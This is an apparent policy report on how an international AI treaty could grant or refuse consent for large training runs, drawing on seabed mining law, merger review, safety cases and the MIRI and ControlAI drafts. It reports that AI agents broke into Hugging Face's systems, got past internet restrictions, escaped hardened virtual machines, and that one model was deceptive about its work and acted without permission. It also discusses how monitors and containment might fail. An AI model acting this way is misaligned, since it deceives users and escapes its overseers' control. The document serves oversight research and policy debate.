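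Meanwhile, The Metals Company had looked for another regulator. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters, and the company said it would pursue mining through an American subsidiary. A US rule of January 2026 lets companies apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (Legal 500, 2026) still lists legal risks for companies that mine under American authority.

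The Council responded by asking the Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd, largely prompted the inquiry, and both sued the Authority. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for such cases, issued interim orders in its first contentious proceedings. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), the orders suggest that the Authority has a duty of procedural fairness when it exercises its discretion. The orders do not decide the merits, and the case arose from the Authority's supervision of its contractors, so it may never settle whether Nauru read the two-year clause correctly.

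### How opponents kept a veto

Article 6 and the Council's voting rules make it very hard to refuse a plan that the Commission has recommended. But the Convention requires the Council to adopt exploitation rules by consensus, which it defines as "the absence of any formal objection". A single Council member can therefore hold up the rules by which the Authority would judge every mining plan, though it could not defeat a recommended plan by itself. This gives a government that opposes mining a strong reason to contest the rules.

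The Authority did adopt regulations for exploring for nodules, and it has issued 31 exploration contracts for various minerals, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The same Commission and Council can evidently approve applicants when the rules are complete. But exploration does less damage than mining and produces no mining revenue to divide, so governments had less to disagree about. Some governments now oppose mining on any terms currently on offer, and the unfinished mining rules give them a convenient way to prevent it.

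An AI treaty could recreate this problem with a clause such as "The Agency shall consent to any run that meets its security standard." If the members have not agreed on a standard when Tarn, the imaginary developer, applies, neither Tarn nor the Agency can show whether the run qualifies. Deemed approval would not help if the deadline applied only after a technical committee had made a recommendation, and the committee was waiting for the standard. The drafters could instead write a provisional standard into the treaty, such as one of RAND's security levels, to apply until the members agreed on another. A government could then no longer block the run by preventing agreement on a standard, though reviewers might still argue about whether Tarn's firewall met the provisional one.

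## Should consent rest on verifiable facts or on judgment?

Legal scholars have long debated the choice between rules and standards, a more general form of the choice between checkable and discretionary grounds.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. A standard here is an open-ended test, not a technical specification such as a RAND security level. Rules and standards usually differ in precision, but Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats precision and timing as separate differences. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court settles what a standard requires afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver went too fast.

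A rule such as a speed limit takes more effort to write than a standard such as "drive at a safe speed", because lawmakers have to work out in advance what speed is safe. But they only do that work once, whereas under the standard every driver has to guess what it means and every court has to work it out again. Rules therefore take less effort overall when people do much the same thing thousands of times, and standards take less when the conduct is rare or varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is.

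The usual complaint about rules is that they cover both too much and too little. Someone driving 60 on an empty road violates a 55 mph limit, while someone driving 50 in fog does not. Lawmakers could partly fix this by adding a lower limit for fog, so some of the problem is that the rule is too crude.

Under pre-approval, even if the ground for consent is open-ended, the body decides what it means before the run begins, so a developer can't train a model in the mistaken belief that the law allows it. But the developer may have bought the chips before the body decides. Very large runs are also few and varied, so the cost argument favours a standard.

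*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to national AI regulation. It contrasts principles, which are open-ended requirements such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and building up the regulators' expertise. The regime would probably shift towards rules as everyone learned more.

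Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Some seem as sound internationally as nationally, for example that people understand the risks poorly and that many safety practices are new. Two look weaker internationally. The first is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. An international body would be assessing American practices in front of Chinese officials, and vice versa. The second is that developers can handle uncertainty. A developer may well cope with an unpredictable regulator, but its government may refuse to join a treaty that creates one.

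### Arguments for facts

Predictability matters because developers commit money long before a training run starts. The United States showed what unpredictable approval looks like in June 2026, though for releases and not for training. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available to only a small set of companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory approval, and that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to pass. The essay predicts that officials will refuse every request until they have a standard. That prediction was either too pessimistic or soon out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about three months. Defenders of judgment can add that a body's requirements become clearer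 as it publishes decisions, but the first few applicants have no published decisions to consult.

Verifiable facts also make it easier to treat rivals equally. Reviewers can apply the same test in Texas and Guizhou if consent depends on whether a data centre has an internet connection. When consent depends on their judgment, people may suspect after any refusal that the reviewers would have approved the same plan from a friendlier country. However, governments can write a neutral-looking list around conditions that their own companies already meet.

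A finite list of conditions also gives opponents fewer ways to stall an application, though opponents of seabed mining stalled applications by delaying the rules themselves.

Breaches of a factual condition are also easier to see. Inspectors who find a cable where the treaty forbids one can photograph it, and other governments need not debate what the developer intended. Establishing a breach of a duty to train "safely" mostly means arguing about risk. However, a forbidden cable may be harmless, and a dangerous run may comply with every condition.

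### Arguments for judgment

A list of triggers written in advance reflects the dangers known when it was written. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done for users, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. A rule based on size or general ability would probably have treated the two models alike. But OpenAI discovered the difference by testing a trained model, so a reviewer with complete discretion might also have missed it before training.

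Fixed conditions can also block harmless runs. Suppose a treaty requires automated monitors to read a model's written reasoning throughout training. A very large weather model produces no written reasoning, so it could never qualify for approval. The drafters could add an exception for weather models, but they would also need to anticipate other cases like it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues for looking beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture of AI companies. thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined people can game any rules. That is probably true, but a company that games a checklist can also write a misleading report for a panel of experts, so judgment helps only if the reviewers can independently check what the report says.

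Numerical thresholds can still depend on judgment. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the policies that AI companies use to decide when to build larger models, chiefly the first version of Anthropic's. It finds that they lack rigorous justification for their numerical thresholds, and it criticises their open-ended safety levels and the limits of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A treaty that adopted a company's threshold would therefore still rely on the company's guess about where to set it.

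### Counting the mistakes

As an invented example, suppose an authority receives 200 applications, 10 for dangerous training runs and 190 for safe ones. A reviewer would refuse 8 of the dangerous runs and 19 of the safe ones, while a fixed list of conditions would stop 6 of the dangerous runs and 9 of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve everything** | 10 | 0 |
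| **Apply the list** | 4 | 9 |
| **Use the reviewer** | 2 | 19 |
| **Refuse everything** | 0 | 190 |

The reviewer stops two more dangerous runs than the list but refuses ten more safe ones, or five for each extra dangerous run stopped. Refusing everything would stop the last two dangerous runs but also block another 171 safe ones, or about 86 for each. Someone who thinks allowing a dangerous run is as bad as refusing 20 safe ones should therefore choose the reviewer. Someone who fears that a single run could kill millions of people may prefer to refuse everything, even though the reviewer stops 80 per cent of dangerous runs.

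Even this rather good reviewer refuses 27 runs, of which 19 are safe. About 70 per cent of the refused developers would have a justified grievance, but none could prove it, because a refused run never takes place. The authority may learn from its mistake when it approves a dangerous run, but rarely when it refuses a safe one, so it may well become stricter than it should.

Bias weakens the case for judgment. Suppose the applications are divided equally between two rival blocs, so that each has 5 dangerous runs and 95 safe ones. The reviewers favour the first bloc, approving all its safe runs and catching only 2 of its dangerous ones. They catch all 5 of the second bloc's dangerous runs but also refuse 38 of its safe ones. Altogether they stop one more dangerous run than the list (7 in total) and refuse 29 more safe ones, compared with 5 more for each extra dangerous run stopped when they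 were unbiased. All the safe runs they refuse belong to the second bloc.

Distrust can do as much damage even when the reviewer is unbiased. Suppose the second bloc expects the fair reviewer to treat it unfairly, so it leaves the treaty and trains whatever it likes. The reviewer catches 4 of the first bloc's 5 dangerous runs and none of the second bloc's 5, so 6 go ahead. If both blocs had stayed under the list, only 4 would have gone ahead.

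This result depends on whether the list keeps stopping dangerous runs. If developers learn to satisfy it without becoming any safer, so that it stops only 3 dangerous runs and lets 7 go ahead, the fair reviewer does better even if half the world doesn't take part. A drafter would want to know how quickly developers learn to game a list and how readily governments abandon a reviewer, but nobody has measured either for AI training.

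### A safety case as the ground for consent

A safety case lets the developer propose its own reasons for consent, so no one has to write every condition in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deploying a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. A safety case for training is harder to make because the finished model isn't available to test.

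Tarn, the imaginary developer, might first claim that its run is very unlikely to cause a serious accident. It could support this with narrower claims, such as that the model can't reach outside computers, that monitors will detect any attempt to do so, and that staff will stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of test attacks on Tarn's own network or the share of planted violations that the monitors caught. A reviewer would test each part of the argument and look for gaps between the parts. For instance, if the monitors ran on the same network as the model, one break-in might defeat both the containment and the monitoring.

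OpenAI began requiring something like this of itself in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, also announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

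OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

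*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a proposed procedure in which a colleague must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

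OpenAI is still approving its own work, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. thezvi doubts that even full compliance would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Their finding is a good reason to have someone else check a safety case, although a vulnerability does not necessarily make a run unacceptable.

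### What an outsider could verify

Most claims in a safety case combine a fact with a prediction. The table separates them, using safeguards that OpenAI has adopted or proposed.

| Part of the safety case | What an outside party with access could confirm | What experts would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Containment** | The training cluster has no live internet connection, and the developer has carried out the listed attack tests. | Whether a more capable model could find a way out that the tests missed |
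| **Monitoring** | Staff dismissed every top-priority alert as false or paused the activity within 30 minutes. | Whether the monitors would notice a new kind of misbehaviour |
| **Alignment training** | Staff reviewed the listed datasets, and the reported test scores match the records. | Whether the scores reflect good behaviour or a model that recognises tests |
| **Internal review** | A colleague filed a dissent, the team answered it and the named leaders signed. | Whether the answer was good and the remaining risk is acceptable |

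Containment looks like the easiest part to check, but it also requires judgment. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was calling it the responsible approach to train frontier models without live internet access. An inspector can trace cables and read network settings to confirm that nobody has provided a connection. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own attacking agents found new routes to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program. Experts therefore have to judge how likely a model is to make a connection itself.

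The middle column also assumes good access. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will test claims including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

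Apollo must omit what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo could therefore verify a claim that readers of its report have to take on trust. Under a treaty, those readers would include rival governments, which might want their own inspector.

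Outsiders may also be unable to verify a numerical trigger. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a capability threshold based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so third parties cannot verify them.

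### Choosing which cases to review

A body can also use judgment to decide which runs need its consent. Suppose the treaty sets the trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Agency hears about an alarming run at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It might want to review the run anyway. The European Commission tried something similar with company mergers.

EU law generally requires the European Commission's approval for mergers above set thresholds. Illumina, an American company, wanted to buy GRAIL, which was developing tests for early cancer. GRAIL had no revenue in Europe, and the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor the relevant national ones, as Eubelius' *Illumina/GRAIL* explains. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows national authorities to refer some smaller deals to the Commission. Six countries did so after the Commission encouraged them to, and the Commission blocked the deal in 2022.

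A lower EU court upheld the Commission's power to review the deal, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling on 3 September 2024. The Commission may neither encourage nor accept a referral from a national authority that could not examine the deal under its own law, according to the Court's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). The law firm Covington reports that the Court considered the history, context and purpose of Article 22. Mondaq's *The EU Court of Justice's judgment in Illumina/GRAIL* stresses the weight the judgment gives to predictability for the merging companies.

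The Commission had a serious reason for wanting the power. Its 2021 study found that some deals below the thresholds could still harm competition, as it noted in a statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Part of the power survives because some member states can call in small deals under their own laws and then refer them, and more are acquiring this ability. JD Supra's *Illumina/Grail* adds that officials have hinted at reviewing troublesome deals afterwards, under the rules against abuse of market dominance. Reviewing afterwards would be much less useful for AI, since a model may cause harm during training.

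The judgment suggests that drafters who want the Agency to be able to call in smaller cases should grant that power expressly. But the Court interpreted one regulation, so its judgment doesn't bind an AI authority or imply that such a power is a bad idea. Drafters should also consider how long appeals take. *Mind the Gap*, by Kar, Pepper and colleagues, notes that the companies had unwound their merger by the time Illumina won. Similarly, a developer might win its appeal only after its chips had aged by two years.

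### Designs for bounded discretion

A treaty could decide the easy part of an application on verifiable facts and limit the reviewers' discretion over the rest. Tarn would first have to meet a short list of checkable conditions, perhaps a full chip inventory, no live internet connection and tamper-proof logs. The Agency could not consent until inspectors had confirmed them. It would then read the safety case, but could refuse only on listed safety grounds, much as the 1956 compromise limited the reasons for rejecting a reactor design. It could not refuse because of the run's cost, the model's usefulness or the developer's nationality.

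The burden of proof could shift from Tarn to the Agency during the review. Tarn would first have to support every claim in its safety case. If the Agency still wanted to refuse consent, it would have to identify the claim that failed and explain why. Unlike a statement that the Agency is not satisfied, a finding that the monitors caught 70 per cent of planted violations when the safety case needs 95 gives Tarn something to fix or dispute.

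Voting rules can reduce mistakes, too. Suppose three reviewers each have the error rates in the earlier example and err independently. If any one of them can veto a run, as OpenAI's leaders can, they will miss almost no dangerous runs but refuse about 51 of the 190 safe ones. If refusal needs two votes out of three, they will miss about 1 dangerous run and refuse about 5 safe ones, fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer would make. Real reviewers would do worse because they would read the same documents and make some of the same mistakes. Giving each government a veto would also let any one of them stop a rival's run.

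The review period should start when Tarn has supplied the items on a published list, so that nobody can delay it by calling the application incomplete. The Agency might have 60 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. Treating silence after that as approval seems hard to defend if a mistake could be catastrophic. If silence means refusal, Tarn needs a quick way to appeal to someone who can order the Agency to decide.

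An appeal tribunal could fully re-examine facts, including whether the site had an internet connection. On matters of judgment, it would be unwise to let three judges redo the experts' forecast, but they could check whether the Agency used a permitted ground, considered the evidence and treated similar applicants alike. The treaty could give them 30 days to rule and keep the run on hold until they do.

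If the Agency may call in runs below the threshold, the treaty could limit that power to a fixed band, for example 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and to the two weeks after the developer gives notice. The Agency would need a two-thirds vote and would have to give written reasons. Developers below the band would know they were free to start, and those in the band would learn within two weeks whether the Agency was calling in their run.

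Some judgments could later become rules. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed this sequence for model releases. A new body would first review models that companies submitted voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests would become compulsory once the tests had proved effective. A training authority could likewise publish the reasons for its decisions and add a condition to the checkable list after reviewers had relied on that condition several times. OpenAI's ban on internet access during training would be an early candidate.

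## What do current proposals for AI pre-approval leave to judgment?

Several groups have drafted rules that would require developers to get consent before a large training run. The most detailed come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods. MIRI has published two versions of a proposed treaty, which set the same limits on training but differ on who may refuse a run and what happens if nobody decides. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes a licence from a national regulator.

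| | MIRI's online draft | MIRI's November paper | ControlAI's training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (larger runs are illegal) | The same | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Ground for refusal** | Too little access to the training data | Too little access to the data, techniques missing from an approved list, or an inspector's unexplained refusal | A plan for managing risks that fails the regulator's safety requirements |
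| **Who decides** | A new international agency | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can block the run | A national regulator |
| **Silence** | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time | The run can't start | No deadline |
| **Appeal** | Only against excessive delay | None in the article on training | None |

### MIRI's limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a better guide to what MIRI now proposes than the earlier online draft, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, keeps the paper's limits. Aaron Scher of MIRI presented treaty text in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, shortly before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and said that a forthcoming paper might differ. The book's website carries an annotated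 version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The paper followed in November 2025 and appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026.

Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require pre-approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered many existing models. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used about twenty times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times the limit. MIRI therefore offers pre-approval only for medium-sized runs, not for frontier runs.

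MIRI chose 10²⁴ because it expects smaller models to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and it wanted some margin in case algorithms improve. It chose 10²² because a hobbyist wouldn't reach that by accident. More generally, it uses numbers to avoid disputes between governments that interpret a qualitative term differently. The drafters admit that their numbers are guesses, and in the online version they add that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

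Both drafts also set a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models that were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models and had published the parameters of many of them, so no treaty could stop people from using the copies they already have.

### Thirty days of silence

*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's online draft, which covers training, begins with a duty to notify. Before a run starts, a government must report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, supply the training code, estimate the FLOP and let the Agency's staff see the data under supervision. Two later sentences turn this into pre-approval by letting the Agency deny the run if its staff can't see enough of the data, and by treating 30 days without a response as approval.

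But the Agency can repeatedly extend the 30 days by giving notice that it needs longer. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, plans a translation model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its government files the report on 1 March. If nobody at the Agency replies, Tarn may start on 31 March. If an official sends a one-line notice on 30 March, Tarn has to wait, and the official can send another notice in April. The deadline therefore protects Tarn only when the Agency fails to respond, and the Agency can still put off a decision indefinitely. The seabed treaties have a similar weakness, since the Council there may extend its own 60-day limit.

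Tarn's government could appeal against "excessive" delay to the Agency's director or its Executive Council. The director manages the staff reviewing the application, so the Council looks more useful. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, the Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten chosen in regional elections. Ten members make a quorum, most decisions need a simple majority, and no government has a veto, so six votes could be enough to make the Agency decide.

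The draft is less clear about the reasons for which the Agency may refuse approval. The article gives only one, lack of access to the data. If there are no others, the Agency must approve every run below 10²⁴ FLOP once its staff have seen the data, even if they object to the plan. But the article also lets the Council grant "a presumption of approval" to some activities, such as medical technology. That presumption would add almost nothing if the Agency already had to approve everyone who opened their data, so the drafters probably meant the Agency to have wider discretion. The draft should state this directly so that developers don't have to infer it from a clause about exceptions.

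### Two signatures

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be at the training site and to approve the run in writing, and "either may withhold approval or require modifications". The inspectors have no deadline, so either can block a run by not responding. If the American inspector approves within a week and the Chinese inspector doesn't, the developer can't start, whether the Chinese inspector has found something alarming, wants another month or has been told by Beijing to wait. The paper does commit governments to a general process for settling disputes, but its article on training doesn't provide for an appeal.

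The inspectors must also confirm that Tarn's code uses only techniques on an approved list, which the paper calls a whitelist. Inspectors "shall" verify the techniques but "may" withhold approval, which suggests that they can still refuse to sign after verifying, though one could argue that verification is their whole job. Nauru's paper on seabed mining relies on the same contrast between an obligation and a choice.

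MIRI moved power from an agency to two governments because it doubts that the United States and China would trust each other or rely on someone else's inspections, and it wants each to check the other while giving up as little autonomy as possible. No AI agreement would work without both countries. The mutual veto may discourage either government from blocking the other's training runs without good reason, since the other could retaliate. But it may also stop all medium-sized training during the next dispute over Taiwan.

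Other countries would be at a disadvantage. A British or Indian developer would need signatures from both the American and Chinese inspectors, but its own government would have no inspector who could withhold a signature from American or Chinese developers. MIRI leaves open which countries might later join the Executive Council, which would start with only those two members, but the clause on inspectors names the United States and China. The IAEA's Statute drew a similar complaint in 1956, though under MIRI's proposal the two strongest countries would at least inspect each other.

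Two governments would have a veto over runs that MIRI itself expects to be safe, partly because reviewing those runs helps catch forbidden research. MIRI cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level that requires approval. Single inventions can speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Both MIRI drafts therefore restrict research into better methods, and an unfamiliar technique in a medium-sized run would be evidence that someone had broken those restrictions.

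That is a good reason to delay a run that uses a new technique, but not to let an inspector put off a decision indefinitely when all of a run's techniques are on the list. MIRI could have kept the 30-day rule for runs of the second kind, since by its own account mistakenly approving one would do little harm.

### Which words could an outsider check?

A third government with access to the site and the papers could check many of the conditions in both drafts. It could tell whether the inspectors were physically present, whether they signed, how many days had passed, and whether Tarn had supplied its code. It could also check the FLOP figures if the counting rules are good enough and someone can watch the run.

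The approved list is checkable in the easy cases. If Tarn uses a standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that is on the list, two competent engineers should agree that it is approved. They may not agree once Tarn has altered three lines of its code. The paper's definition of a method covers model designs, data selection, training procedures and ways of splitting work between chips, and developers adjust all of these constantly. The treaty's technical staff would propose the list, and either the United States or China could block a change to it. An inspector could apply the list mechanically even while the two governments disagreed about what should be on it.

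Both drafts also leave some terms for the international staff to interpret. The staff decide whether access to the data is "sufficient", and the text expressly gives them discretion to refuse on that ground. Even the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP has exceptions for activities that the director-general considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. In the online draft, an exception needs two-thirds of the Council, or ten votes if everyone takes part. In the November paper, the director-general can grant one unless the United States or China objects.

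The vaguest term, "worrisome", applies once training has started. The international staff may ask for copies of the partly trained model, and if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", they may pause the run, or a class of runs, until they think it is safe to continue. Neither draft defines "worrisome". Suppose Tarn's half-trained model correctly answers 40 per cent of a set of questions on laboratory technique, and its predecessor answered 30 per cent. One evaluator might call that ordinary progress, while another might be alarmed because half the training is still to come. Because an order can cover a class of runs, the staff could also pause a competitor's run in response to Tarn's score, even if nobody has tested the competitor's model.

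Judgment is easier to defend here than at the approval stage because the evaluators have a model to examine, but it still needs limits. Neither article on training requires the staff to give reasons for a pause, sets a date by which they must review it, or provides for an appeal. The online draft also bars the Agency from sharing information about a declared run unless it finds a violation. This protects trade secrets, but a model can be worrying without violating anything, so other governments would learn that the Agency had stopped a run but not why. The November paper requires the staff to share information with the United States and China, which could repeat the tests.

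A drafter could replace "worrisome" with named tests and scores. Those tests would miss new dangers, so the staff might keep the power to pause a run for two weeks for any other reason. They would have to explain the pause in writing and use the time to design a test for their concern.

Article II of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* requires governments to assume that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. The November paper keeps this rule, which works much like the "red light" of 1946. An accuser would have to prove the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, but not what the developer intended.

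The most serious objection to MIRI's plan is that it would give governments broad powers they could abuse. They would restrict research, monitor the people capable of doing it, and gather most AI chips into supervised sites. MIRI accepts this danger but thinks a private company with a superintelligence would concentrate power far more. It also argues that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as its training. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will find these restrictions absurd. The conditions for ending them are also mostly matters of judgment, such as a consensus that methods for keeping superintelligent AI under control work.

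### Licences

ControlAI would put the trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP and leave the decision to national regulators. An American developer would have to submit "detailed risk mitigation plans", including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks turn out to be unacceptable. A version for other countries also requires the plans to match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The regulator could easily check that a shutdown procedure exists, but experts would have to judge whether it would work on a model nobody has trained yet. Neither version specifies how good a plan has to be.

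The proposal also bans certain capabilities, even in models below the threshold. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems, or reach outside its designated environment where the regulator considers this unsafe. Developers also must not develop a system without a safety case for its dangerous capabilities. So a developer needs no training licence for a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the run may still break the law, and the developer can't find out until it has a model to test. ControlAI's version for other countries would let the regulator revoke licences, delete models and prosecute developers who break these bans.

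Neither version gives the regulator a deadline for deciding on a training licence. ControlAI suggests that the American regulator could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, partly so that it acts promptly. Fees may well pay for more reviewers, but a developer still wouldn't know what happens if the reviewers can't agree. ControlAI does propose automatic approval for a different licence, which covers applications built on an already licensed model, as long as they add no "significant" upgrade in capability. Reviewers could disagree about what counts as "significant", but they could at least compare the application with the existing model.

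It is also unclear whether the training licence amounts to pre-approval of each run. ControlAI proposes licensing developers who aim to train large models, but does not say whether a firm needs a new licence for its next model.

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's international plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. National laws would come first, and international institutions would then keep rivalry from undoing them. Miotti had earlier worked on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium. The draft borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

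*A Narrow Path* includes a ban on AIs improving other AIs, and a dispute about that ban shows how a checkable definition can go wrong. A reader suspected that the ban would add little safety and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. Its authors replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. An inspector could apply that test without much trouble. But a later comment suggested that the definition would still cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since optimisation produces those too. If so, the definition hardly narrows the ban.

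Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human describes a way to enforce approval through the chips. An authority would license a certain amount of training, and the hardware would need fresh permission to go beyond it. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP were licensed in a hundred equal portions, the developer would need permission a hundred times. The chips would stop if the authority didn't respond, which is the harshest default in any of the proposals, and the run would already have cost a great deal. But the authority could make its first decision on little evidence and revise it as the model developed. Deciding what counts towards the total also requires judgment. Aguirre includes earlier computations that fed into the training, such as those that prepared the data, back to the point where a person made a "significant change" to the input.

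Belfield leaves pre-approval to national regulators. His international agency would start by running evaluations and building up the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work. Two countries could apply his test of whether the risks are low enough quite differently, and the agency could object but could not refuse approval itself.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". In any conditional treaty, much of the discretion lies with whoever decides that the condition has been met. Drafters would have to name that body and specify what evidence it needs, or the argument about approving runs would just happen earlier.

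### Thresholds a thousandfold apart

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify compute thresholds:

| | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's November paper** | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | None | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| ***A Narrow Path*** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| **Aguirre** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The MIRI row matches MIRI's own text. ControlAI's licensing proposal has the same 10²⁵ FLOP trigger as *A Narrow Path*. The remaining figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of the proposals.

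A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under MIRI's treaty, but the other three proposals would let the developer start without seeking approval. A run the size of GPT-4's would be illegal under both MIRI's treaty and Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, and would need a licence under the other two. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban with no approval process, which leaves no discretion over individual runs but also no way to permit a harmless large model.

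MIRI's proposal and *A Narrow Path* both aim to prevent superintelligence and don't disagree about how to count compute, but the thresholds for their bans are a thousandfold apart. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, that gap represents a little over six years of progress in algorithms. An inspector may be able to check whether a run crosses 10²⁴ or 10²⁷, but choosing between those thresholds depends on guessing where danger begins and deciding how much margin to leave.

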